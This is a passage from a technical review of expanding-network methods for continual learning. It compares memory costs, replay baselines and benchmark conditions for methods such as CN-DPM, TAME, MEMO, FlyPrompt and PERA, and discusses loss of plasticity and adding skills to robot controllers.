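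The saving would not last in a long stream. The published layer sizes imply that a separate expert has 167,738 parameters. With sharing, the second expert adds 87,322, and each one after that adds 1,184 more than its predecessor because it has more features to read. This calculation reproduces the published totals for five and six experts, and it can be extended:

| Experts | With sharing | Without sharing |
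|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 million | 0.84 million |
| 10 | 1.00 million | 1.68 million |
| 100 | 14.6 million | 16.8 million |
| 1,000 | 678 million | 168 million |

From 138 experts onwards, sharing costs more than it saves. Limiting how many earlier experts a new one reads would avoid this.

### Exchanging a network for images

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, calculated how many images fit in the memory used by one network. A ResNet-32 has 463,504 parameters, which take up 1.85 million bytes, and a CIFAR image takes up 3,072 bytes, so one network uses as much memory as 603 images. A ResNet-18 uses as much memory as 297 ImageNet photographs. Using this memory for images instead improves older methods considerably. When Zhou and colleagues gave iCaRL, a replay method from 2017, as much memory for images as an expanding method uses for its extra networks, its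 average accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 62% to 70%.

They also asked whether each new task needs a whole new network. During training on new classes, the shallow layers had small gradients and changed little, while the deep layers changed a lot. Across ten networks trained one after another, the shallow features were very similar and the deep ones differed. Their method, MEMO, therefore shares the shallow layers, duplicates only the last group of layers for each task, and uses the saved memory to store images. The saving is modest because that last group contains about three quarters of a ResNet-32's weights. After ten tasks on CIFAR-100, MEMO has 3.62 million parameters and DER has 4.63 million, so MEMO can store 1,312 more images in the same memory.

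MEMO gives up part of DER's guarantee against forgetting. Freezing the shared layers worked best when the first task had 50 classes, but when it had only ten, the layers were too specialised and it was better to keep training them. This training changes the inputs to the frozen deep layers, so their outputs for old images can drift.

The next table gives final accuracy when every method uses as much memory as DER. Plain replay and WA each keep one network and use the remaining memory to store images. WA also uses distillation and corrects the classifier's bias toward new classes.

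| Stream | Memory | Images, replay and WA | Images, DER | Replay | WA | DER | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 23.5 MB | 7,431 | 2,000 | 55.6% | 59.3% | 60.3% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 41.2 MB | 13,466 | 2,000 | 58.8% | 61.0% | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| ImageNet-100, 11 tasks | 756 MB | 4,970 | 2,000 | 51.3% | 58.0% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet-1000, 10 tasks | 3,297 MB | 22,672 | 20,000 | 39.4% | 43.2% | 58.3% | 57.4% |

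On CIFAR-100, DER beats WA by one point with ten tasks, but with 20 tasks even plain replay beats DER. On ImageNet, the growing methods beat the others easily. Much of this difference is probably due to how much of each training set fits in the memory that one network uses. The memory for one ResNet-32 can hold 1.2% of the CIFAR-100 training set, whereas the memory for one ResNet-18 can hold only about 0.2% of ImageNet-100. On ImageNet-1000, the memory for nine extra networks would hold fewer than three more images per class.

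On CIFAR-100, storing images works better than growing the network when the memory budget is small. At 7.6 MB, enough for one ResNet-32 and 2,000 images, the growing methods have room only for tiny networks with two convolutional layers, and Zhou and colleagues found that they performed worse than replay methods. At 12.4 MB, the growing methods could use ResNet-14s and already outperformed replay. On ImageNet-100, MEMO was ahead even at the smallest budget tested, 329 MB.

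This comparison overstates the memory that both approaches need. It uses DER without its channel masks, which removed most of the parameters in the experiments by Yan and colleagues, freeing memory that could have held thousands of CIFAR images. It also counts uncompressed images. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) puts 20,000 ImageNet photographs at about 3,010 MB, or 67 times the size of a ResNet-18. If JPEG compression reduced each photograph to a tenth of its size, one ResNet-18 would take up as much memory as 3,000 images instead of 297. *No Forgetting Learning* also argues that larger buffers can't make up for the advantages of growing networks. That agrees with the ImageNet results above, but not with the 20-task result on CIFAR-100.

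TAME's published accuracy looks less impressive beside these figures. It reached 62.39% on a 20-task version of CIFAR-100 with about 71 MB of parameters and images, and its selector was pre-trained. MEMO reached 62.6% with 41 MB, although it was given the task boundaries. TAME's scoring may imply that its true class-incremental accuracy is nearer 55%, in which case plain replay with 41 MB would also have done better.

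### CN-DPM against plain replay

Lee and colleagues compared CN-DPM with a replay network that kept a random sample of 1,000 images. CN-DPM's short-term memory also held 1,000 images. They presented each stream in three ways:

| Stream | Presentation | Replay | CN-DPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR-10 | one pass | 44.00% | 45.21% |
| Split-CIFAR-10 | ten passes over each task in turn | 43.82% | 46.98% |
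| Split-CIFAR-10 | whole sequence ten times | 51.44% | 47.10% |
| Split-CIFAR-100 | one pass | 10.01% | 20.10% |
| Split-CIFAR-100 | ten passes over each task in turn | 6.61% | 20.95% |
| Split-CIFAR-100 | whole sequence ten times | 14.53% | 20.67% |

Replay does badly on Split-CIFAR-100 because a memory of 1,000 images holds only ten per class by the end of the stream. The network overfits to these few images because it sees them repeatedly, which is also why longer training on each task makes replay worse. CN-DPM avoids this problem because its experts forget almost nothing. But the test is also lenient for CN-DPM, because any network learns little from a single pass. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached only 20.46% after one pass over the shuffled data. After ten passes it reached 54.58%, while CN-DPM stayed at about 21%.

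Repeating the whole sequence helps replay for two reasons. Lee and colleagues point out that each return of a task puts new images of it into the buffer, which reduces overfitting. The stream itself also brings back old classes, so the network trains on old and new images together and learns to tell classes from different tasks apart. CN-DPM gains almost nothing from the repetition, and its 47.10% is practically the score it gets from ten passes over each task in turn. Each of its density models still trains mostly on its own task, which does little to improve the choice of expert.

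The two systems used different amounts of memory. On Split-CIFAR-10, CN-DPM had 4.60 million parameters and the replay network had 11.2 million, so CN-DPM lost the repeated test with a much smaller model. On Split-CIFAR-100, CN-DPM had 19.2 million, about 8 million more than the replay network. Those extra parameters take as much memory as 10,400 images, which would have made the replay network's buffer 11 times as large. More images would probably have helped replay a lot. Doubling the buffer from 500 to 1,000 images raised its accuracy after one pass from 33.53% to 44.00% on Split-CIFAR-10, and from 6.24% to 10.01% on Split-CIFAR-100. The same doubling raised CN-DPM's accuracy by only about two points on Split-CIFAR-10 and one point on Split-CIFAR-100.

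An independent test by Mai and colleagues comes close to supplying the missing comparison. On Split-CIFAR-100 with randomly grouped classes and a single pass over the stream, they obtained these results:

| Method | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| iCaRL | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| GDumb | 10.4% | 28.8% |
| CN-DPM | 14.0% | – |

GDumb stores a balanced set of images and trains a new network on them whenever it has to make predictions. Ten thousand images and a full ResNet-18 take about 76 MB, and CN-DPM's 19.2 million parameters take 77 MB. If Mai and colleagues used a CN-DPM of that size, GDumb was twice as accurate with about the same memory. On CORe50, CN-DPM reached only 7.6% accuracy, against 23.5% for plain replay, and Mai and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to settings. CN-DPM also took the longest to train of the methods they tested.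 GDumb took the second longest because it retrains from scratch at every evaluation.

### When storage is cheap

As classes accumulate, a replay buffer of fixed size holds fewer images per class, while a buffer that stores a fixed number of images per class grows linearly. According to *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026), methods that select representative images usually need up to 100 per class to stay competitive. For a CIFAR task with five classes, that is 500 images, which take up nearly as much memory as a ResNet-32.

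Storing many examples is often affordable. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, note that a cloud server with eight A100 processors can cost over $30 an hour, while storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month. They therefore compared methods by training time, at several buffer sizes, on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Forgetting fell substantially once the buffer held 200 images (presumably per class), or 40% of the training data. With such buffers, plain replay took much less time to train than DER, FOSTER and MEMO. Cho and colleagues state in one place that replay was also more accurate than the sophisticated methods, and in another that many of those methods were marginally more accurate than replay. The accuracies were probably close, which would mean that the growing methods gained little from their extra parameters and training time.

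Large buffers make new tasks harder to learn. If a learner stores everything, the tenth task supplies only a tenth of the training mix, and Cho and colleagues found that accuracy on new tasks generally fell as the buffer grew. To counter this, they reset the less important weights during training and keep a running average of the whole network, which takes about as much computation as plain replay.

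The training time of replay also depends on how often the learner revisits its buffer. If it keeps 40% of every task and goes through the whole buffer with each new one, ten tasks take as much training as 28 tasks without replay, and 100 tasks take as much as 2,080. Expansion without replay avoids this extra training because frozen experts need no further updates. Drawing a fixed number of old images for each new batch also avoids the quadratic growth, but the learner then sees each old image less often. Expansion is also the obvious choice where privacy rules forbid storing old data, provided that its router works without old data too.

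When the experts are small adapters, removing them would free almost no memory for stored examples. One of SEMA's adapters has about 25,000 parameters and takes up 100 KB, less than a single uncompressed photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. It is more useful to compare such systems with a model of fixed size that trains on one task after another without any protection against forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) makes this comparison for large robot-control models trained by reinforcement learning, with a separate LoRA adapter for each task as one of the alternatives, and concludes that these models are natural continual learners. If that holds more widely, some systems may not need a new expert for each task, even when experts take up almost no memory.

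## Do the results hold when the stream has no clean task blocks?

Most experiments with expanding networks use streams in which each task's data arrive in one block and never return. A real stream may mix two kinds of data, repeat earlier ones, or contain far more of some than others. A method that receives no task labels can still depend on the blocks, either because its designer chose the settings with the tasks in mind or because it works only if the kind of data stays the same for a long time.

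### Task information left in the experiments

CN-DPM receives no task labels, but Lee and colleagues set its concentration parameter so that it created one expert per task. They argue that a designer could tune this parameter on early data if later tasks differ from one another by similar amounts. Mai and colleagues ran a similar test, tuning every method on one stream of tasks and then running it once on another stream with the same settings. On Split Mini-ImageNet, a stream of photographs, CN-DPM scored 9.4%, three points more than replay with 1,000 stored images. On CORe50 it scored 7.6%, about the same as a network with no protection against forgetting (7.7%). So tuning on one stream didn't reliably produce settings that worked on another.

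Zhu and colleagues, who ran CN-DPM as a competitor to TAME, report results that support the same conclusion. On the 20 tasks of Permuted MNIST, CN-DPM scored 14.99% with 616,100 parameters. If they used the layer sizes from Lee and colleagues' Split-MNIST experiments, that model had six experts. On the five tasks of Split-MNIST, CN-DPM scored 94.19% with 746,800 parameters, which implies seven or eight experts. The low score on Permuted MNIST may be due to having too few experts, since each would have had to learn three or more tasks on average.

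TAME's experiments use more task information. On Split-CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues made 200 passes over each task and cut the learning rate at the 60th, 120th and 160th pass. This requires someone to have already collected each task's data and to know where they end. TAME could restart the schedule whenever it created an expert, but the schedule depends on repeated passes, so it wouldn't work on a stream that shows each image once.

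TAME's experts are also sized to fit the tasks. For Split-CIFAR-100, each expert has five outputs, one for each class in a task, but Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they mapped the 100 class labels to these outputs. Dividing each label by five and using the remainder would work on their stream, because the tasks contain classes 0 to 4, 5 to 9 and so on. But classes 3 and 8 would then share an output, so an expert that received data from the first two tasks together could not tell them apart. Giving each expert 100 outputs would avoid this problem and remove any doubt about whether the published accuracy measures only how often the model picks the correct output among five.

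The number of classes per task can affect even methods that don't build it into their networks. Korte and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Prabhu and colleagues in which prompt-based continual-learning methods collapsed as the number of classes per task fell to one. In these methods, a prompt is a small set of trainable vectors that a frozen backbone processes along with the image.

### Is TAME really three times as accurate as CN-DPM?

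Zhu and colleagues list TAME at 62.39% on Split-CIFAR-100 and CN-DPM at 20.45%, although Lee and colleagues published 20.10%. The two systems learned under very different conditions:

| Condition | TAME | CN-DPM |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over each task | 200 | 1 |
| Classes in each task | five consecutive class numbers | five similar classes |
| Network that chooses the expert | pre-trained ResNet-18 | autoencoders trained from scratch |
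| Stored images | up to 11,500 | 1,000, for a short time |

More passes alone would probably not have closed the gap, because CN-DPM gained less than a point from making ten passes over each task instead of one. Choosing the right expert matters more. CN-DPM's experts are right about 55% of the time when the correct task is known, and TAME's selector finds the correct task about 79% of the time when tasks consist of similar classes. With a selector that good, CN-DPM's accuracy would be about 0.79 × 0.55, or 43%. Roughly half of the published gap may therefore come from the selector and its stored images, and the rest from better-trained experts, easier groups of classes and possibly the scoring.

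TAME's lead over HCL is much smaller. HCL uses normalising flows (networks that compute explicit probability densities) to identify the task. For this comparison, Zhu and colleagues chose networks to match HCL's, including experts pre-trained on ImageNet. TAME scored 61.06% to HCL's 59.66% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, and 91.32% to 89.44% on Split-CIFAR-10. These results are better evidence of how TAME compares with other task-free methods than its 42-point lead over CN-DPM.

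### Blurred boundaries

Lee and colleagues tested CN-DPM without sharp boundaries on Fuzzy Split-MNIST, in which successive pairs of digits blend.

| Method | Sharp boundaries | Blurred boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 19.43% | 28.41% |
| Replay, 500 images | 85.69% | 88.64% |
| CN-DPM | 93.23% | 93.22% |

CN-DPM was as accurate as before, but replay improved, so CN-DPM's lead shrank from 7.5 points to 4.6. The test is also mild, because CN-DPM never has to separate two unfamiliar pairs of digits that arrive together. Each transition mixes a familiar pair with one new pair, so CN-DPM can send the familiar images to an existing expert and collect the new ones in its short-term memory. CN-DPM had the same number of parameters as on the sharp stream, which implies that it again created exactly five experts.

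Recent work often uses a stream called Si-Blurry. According to *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026), the classes are randomly divided into "disjoint" and "blurry" ones, and both groups are spread over several sessions. Each disjoint class appears in only one session. For the blurry classes, a chosen share of the images is moved to random sessions. The numbers of classes per session and images per class also vary.

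The standard version is less blurred than its name suggests. It has five sessions, half of the classes are blurry, and 10% of the images in those classes are reassigned. On CIFAR-100, that is about 2,500 of the 50,000 training images. If these are spread evenly over the five sessions, a fifth return to their main session, so about 2,000 images, or 4% of the stream, end up outside it.

*FlyPrompt* compares many methods on this stream, with one pass over the data and a frozen vision transformer. Its own method adds a new prompt as an expert for each session. A router picks the expert for each image, using the same kind of running sums as the prototype classifier RanPAC but predicting the expert instead of the class. The sums give exactly the same router as computing it from all the data at once, so later sessions cannot overwrite what it learned from earlier ones.

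The next table gives final accuracy with a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. The first row is FlyPrompt's system without separate experts, and the RanPAC row uses a version adapted to a single pass.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| No separate experts | 73.22% | 37.33% |
| SD-LoRA | 78.91% | 51.97% |
| RanPAC, adapted | 79.92% | 47.33% |
| MISA | 80.75% | 45.08% |
| S-Prompt++ | 83.48% | 49.13% |
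| FlyPrompt | 86.76% | 55.27% |

Adding separate experts alone, without the new router or the averaged output layers, raised accuracy to 83.65% on CIFAR-100 and 52.58% on ImageNet-R. FlyPrompt's advantage over RanPAC depends on the backbone. With a backbone trained further on ImageNet-1K, FlyPrompt scored 80.39% on CIFAR-100 and RanPAC 79.49%, a difference much smaller than the variation between FlyPrompt's runs. FlyPrompt's average accuracy over the stream was still considerably higher.

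The table omits an important baseline, classifying images by class averages of features from a frozen backbone. These averages need only one pass and don't depend on the order of the images, so blurring the task boundaries should not change them. They reached about 61% on ImageNet-R in the RanPAC, SEMA and StaR-MoE papers, compared with 55.27% for FlyPrompt. The pre-trained backbones may differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it casts doubt on whether any expert in the table improved on the frozen features for ImageNet-R.

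Choosing the expert is also different on this stream because a blurry class can appear in several sessions. More than one expert may therefore recognise it, and *FlyPrompt* counts any of them as a correct choice. Even when the earlier systems always received a correct expert, they made many mistakes, partly because their experts share an output layer that keeps changing after an expert's own training ends. FlyPrompt therefore keeps running averages of the output layer for each expert.

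### Do experts need to match the sessions?

*FlyPrompt* also tests a fixed schedule that ignores the sessions. The table gives the system's final accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Sessions | One expert per session | New expert every 10,000 images | Every 5,000 | Every 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.76% | 85.78% | 85.43% | 84.48% |
| 10 | 84.87% | 84.63% | 84.03% | 83.39% |
| 20 | 81.98% | 81.90% | 82.21% | 81.13% |

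The paper concludes that knowing the session boundaries gives no measurable benefit. That is nearly right, but final accuracy was lower with a fixed schedule in eight of the nine cases, by up to 2.3 points. The best evidence is in the last row, where five experts that each covered about four sessions did practically as well as 20 experts that matched the sessions. The case with five sessions and 10,000 images per expert is weaker evidence, because the average session also has 10,000 images.

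Other benchmarks have no blocks. In *DRIFT* (2026), a benchmark for learning on graphs, each task's share of the data rises and falls along a bell curve. Wider curves make the tasks overlap more. If their standard deviation is a fifth of the distance between neighbouring peaks, practically all the data at a peak come from one task. If it equals that distance, and the shares add up to one, the main task supplies only about 40% of the data even at its peak. CN-DPM's short-term memory would then often contain several unfamiliar tasks at once, and TAME would rarely receive a batch that suits a single expert.

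Forgetting is also harder to measure on such streams, because the usual formula compares accuracy on separate tasks. When Korte and colleagues divided their gradually changing stream more finely, with the total amount of training fixed, the network forgot less of the parts similar to the final task and more of the dissimilar parts. Two experiments with the same data and learner can therefore show different patterns of forgetting if they divide the stream differently.

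### When old data return

Recurring tasks are the clearest reason to keep old experts. TAME switched back to its existing experts when Split-MNIST tasks returned, but Zhu and colleagues report only loss curves for these runs, not accuracy. The returning tasks also arrived in complete blocks. The experiment therefore shows that TAME can recognise an old digit task, but not how well the selector works afterwards or what happens if old and new data arrive together.

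Repetition can also help a learner compare classes. If a stream first presents apples with pears and later presents apples with berries, the network can learn to tell apples from berries, which the first block did not require. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2025) uses this in Horde, a system that adjusts the size of an ensemble of feature extractors. Horde uses returning classes to align the extractors and stores no old examples. It was competitive on streams without repetition and achieved the best results on streams with repetition.

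The ranking of methods can reverse when classes repeat. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* reports on a competition in which each finalist's method clearly beat replay with 2,000 stored images on streams with repeated classes. When CIFAR-100 was split into 20 blocks with no repeated classes, the same replay method beat all the finalists. Methods that use repetition well may therefore score poorly on the standard benchmarks, and methods designed for clean blocks may fail on streams without them.

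### When behaviour changes the data

A robot or game-playing agent partly determines its own data. An agent that learns to enter a dungeon starts to see dungeons, and if it forgets how to get there, it stops seeing them. The signals that trigger expansion detect a change in the data but not its cause, as *LargeMonitor* points out for CN-DPM and similar methods. They therefore cannot distinguish an agent's progress from a broken motor.

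According to Lee and colleagues, the system Nagabandi and colleagues used in 2019 learns dynamics models, which predict a robot's next state from its current state and action, and adds a new model under a Dirichlet process prior when a new task appears. Control has an advantage over image classification here because the robot observes the true next state a moment later and can compare all its models on the same step. Suppose the predictions of two models are off by 1 cm and 3 cm, and prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Each such step multiplies the odds in favor of the first model by $e^{(9-1)/8} \approx 2.7$, and ten such steps multiply them by about 22,000.

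An image classifier doesn't receive the correct answer at test time, which is why CN-DPM needs a density model for each expert. Choosing among policies (networks that decide how to act) is also harder than choosing among dynamics models, because the robot can carry out only one action at a time and doesn't observe what the other policies would have achieved.

### Do new experts restore the ability to learn?

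Long training can cause loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. This differs from forgetting, because a network may remember every old task and still learn a new one more slowly than a fresh network would. Loss of plasticity is a particular problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards and its data keep changing.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPHERE*, explain the decline through the effect of a small training step on the network's outputs:

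$$\Delta f = -\eta\, K\, \nabla_f L$$

Here $f$ contains the outputs for a batch of inputs, $\nabla_f L$ shows how the loss depends on them, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each entry of the matrix $K$ measures how similarly two outputs depend on the parameters. If a few eigenvalues of $K$ are much larger than the rest, almost every step changes the outputs in the same few patterns. Luo and colleagues count the usable patterns by the effective rank,

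$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of eigenvalue $i$ in the total. Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is only about 1.2.

Using several experts doesn't prevent this. Luo and colleagues cite experiments by Willi and colleagues in which mixtures of experts became worse at learning as training went on. Luo and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the experts' features varied. In relative terms, it raised a mixture's average success rate by 133% on MetaWorld and 50% on HumanoidBench, two sets of simulated robot tasks.

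A new expert should help because its weights haven't yet been through the earlier training. *Dynamic Mixture of Experts Against Severe Distribution Shifts* tests this with DynamicMoE, which adds experts on a fixed schedule. The first experiment divided Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, into ten parts. A new part joined the training data every 50,000 steps, and the earlier parts stayed available. DynamicMoE added experts at those same steps, so it didn't have to detect the changes.

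Versions of DynamicMoE that added two or four experts at a time kept their initial training accuracy, while a network that started at full size and three other methods of growing a network, including progressive networks, did not. But DynamicMoE started at a lower accuracy than the full-size network, and the version that added one expert at a time didn't maintain its performance.

Besides loss of plasticity, less training per image could explain the other networks' decline. The last stage had ten times as many images as the first but the same number of training steps, so each image appeared a tenth as often. A fresh network trained only on the last stage would show how much of the drop comes from this. The reported results also cover only training accuracy, and the experiment avoids forgetting by keeping all the old data.

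The second experiment used Craftax, a game with several stages that look different and require different skills. An agent trained for a billion steps and gained a second expert in each mixture layer halfway through. It outperformed an otherwise identical agent that kept one expert, and two agents that had the full capacity from the start. In a sample episode, the router switched to the new expert as soon as the agent entered the dungeon. This suggests that the new expert had specialised in the later stage without a label identifying that stage.

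The results are promising, but they come from three random seeds and a single expansion. The paper suggests that agents with full capacity from the start waste some of it on early data. A simpler explanation is that fresh weights alone produced the results. Resetting an existing expert at the same point would test this, because it provides fresh weights without making the network larger.

### Adding skills to a humanoid robot

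*PERA* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds experts to a controller for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. The frozen controller has about 10.4 million parameters, with eight experts that a router chooses among and one that is always active. For each new task, PERA copies an existing expert and trains only the copy and its routing score. This adds about 107,000 parameters, or 1% of the controller. The new expert learns from rewards or from the actions of a separately trained teacher.

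The router runs the two experts with the highest selection scores. A fixed bias in these scores can help a new expert get selected, but the mixture weights depend on the scores without the bias. Suppose two old experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and no bias, while a new one has a score of 1.0 and a bias of 0.8. The new expert's selection score is 1.8, so it replaces the second old expert, but it receives only 27% of the weight.

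With its new experts, PERA completed all ten new tasks. The tasks combine four motions, such as rolling over an obstacle and climbing a step, with different terrains and walls. When Hu and colleagues added experts to another controller, HoloMotion, its average distance from the correct final position fell from 173.36 cm to 28.51 cm, close to the specialist teachers' 27.79 cm. Adding experts can therefore give a frozen controller new skills.

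The evidence on retention is less informative. With the new expert switched off, the robot still completed all 126 of its original motions, but this was guaranteed because switching the expert off restores the original controller exactly. A new expert that is switched on can displace an old one, as in the example above, and Hu and colleagues don't report how well the robot performs the 126 motions in that case. They did test eight fast dances that the expert had not trained on. The share of complete performances rose from 59.38% to 71.88%, so the expert helped with at least some other motions.

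Someone must decide which expert the robot needs and when to turn it on, so the switch supplies task information that a label-free system would have to infer. That is reasonable for a robot that performs requested motions, since the request identifies the skill. A robot that has to notice that the floor has become icy would need another way to choose an expert, and PERA doesn't provide one.
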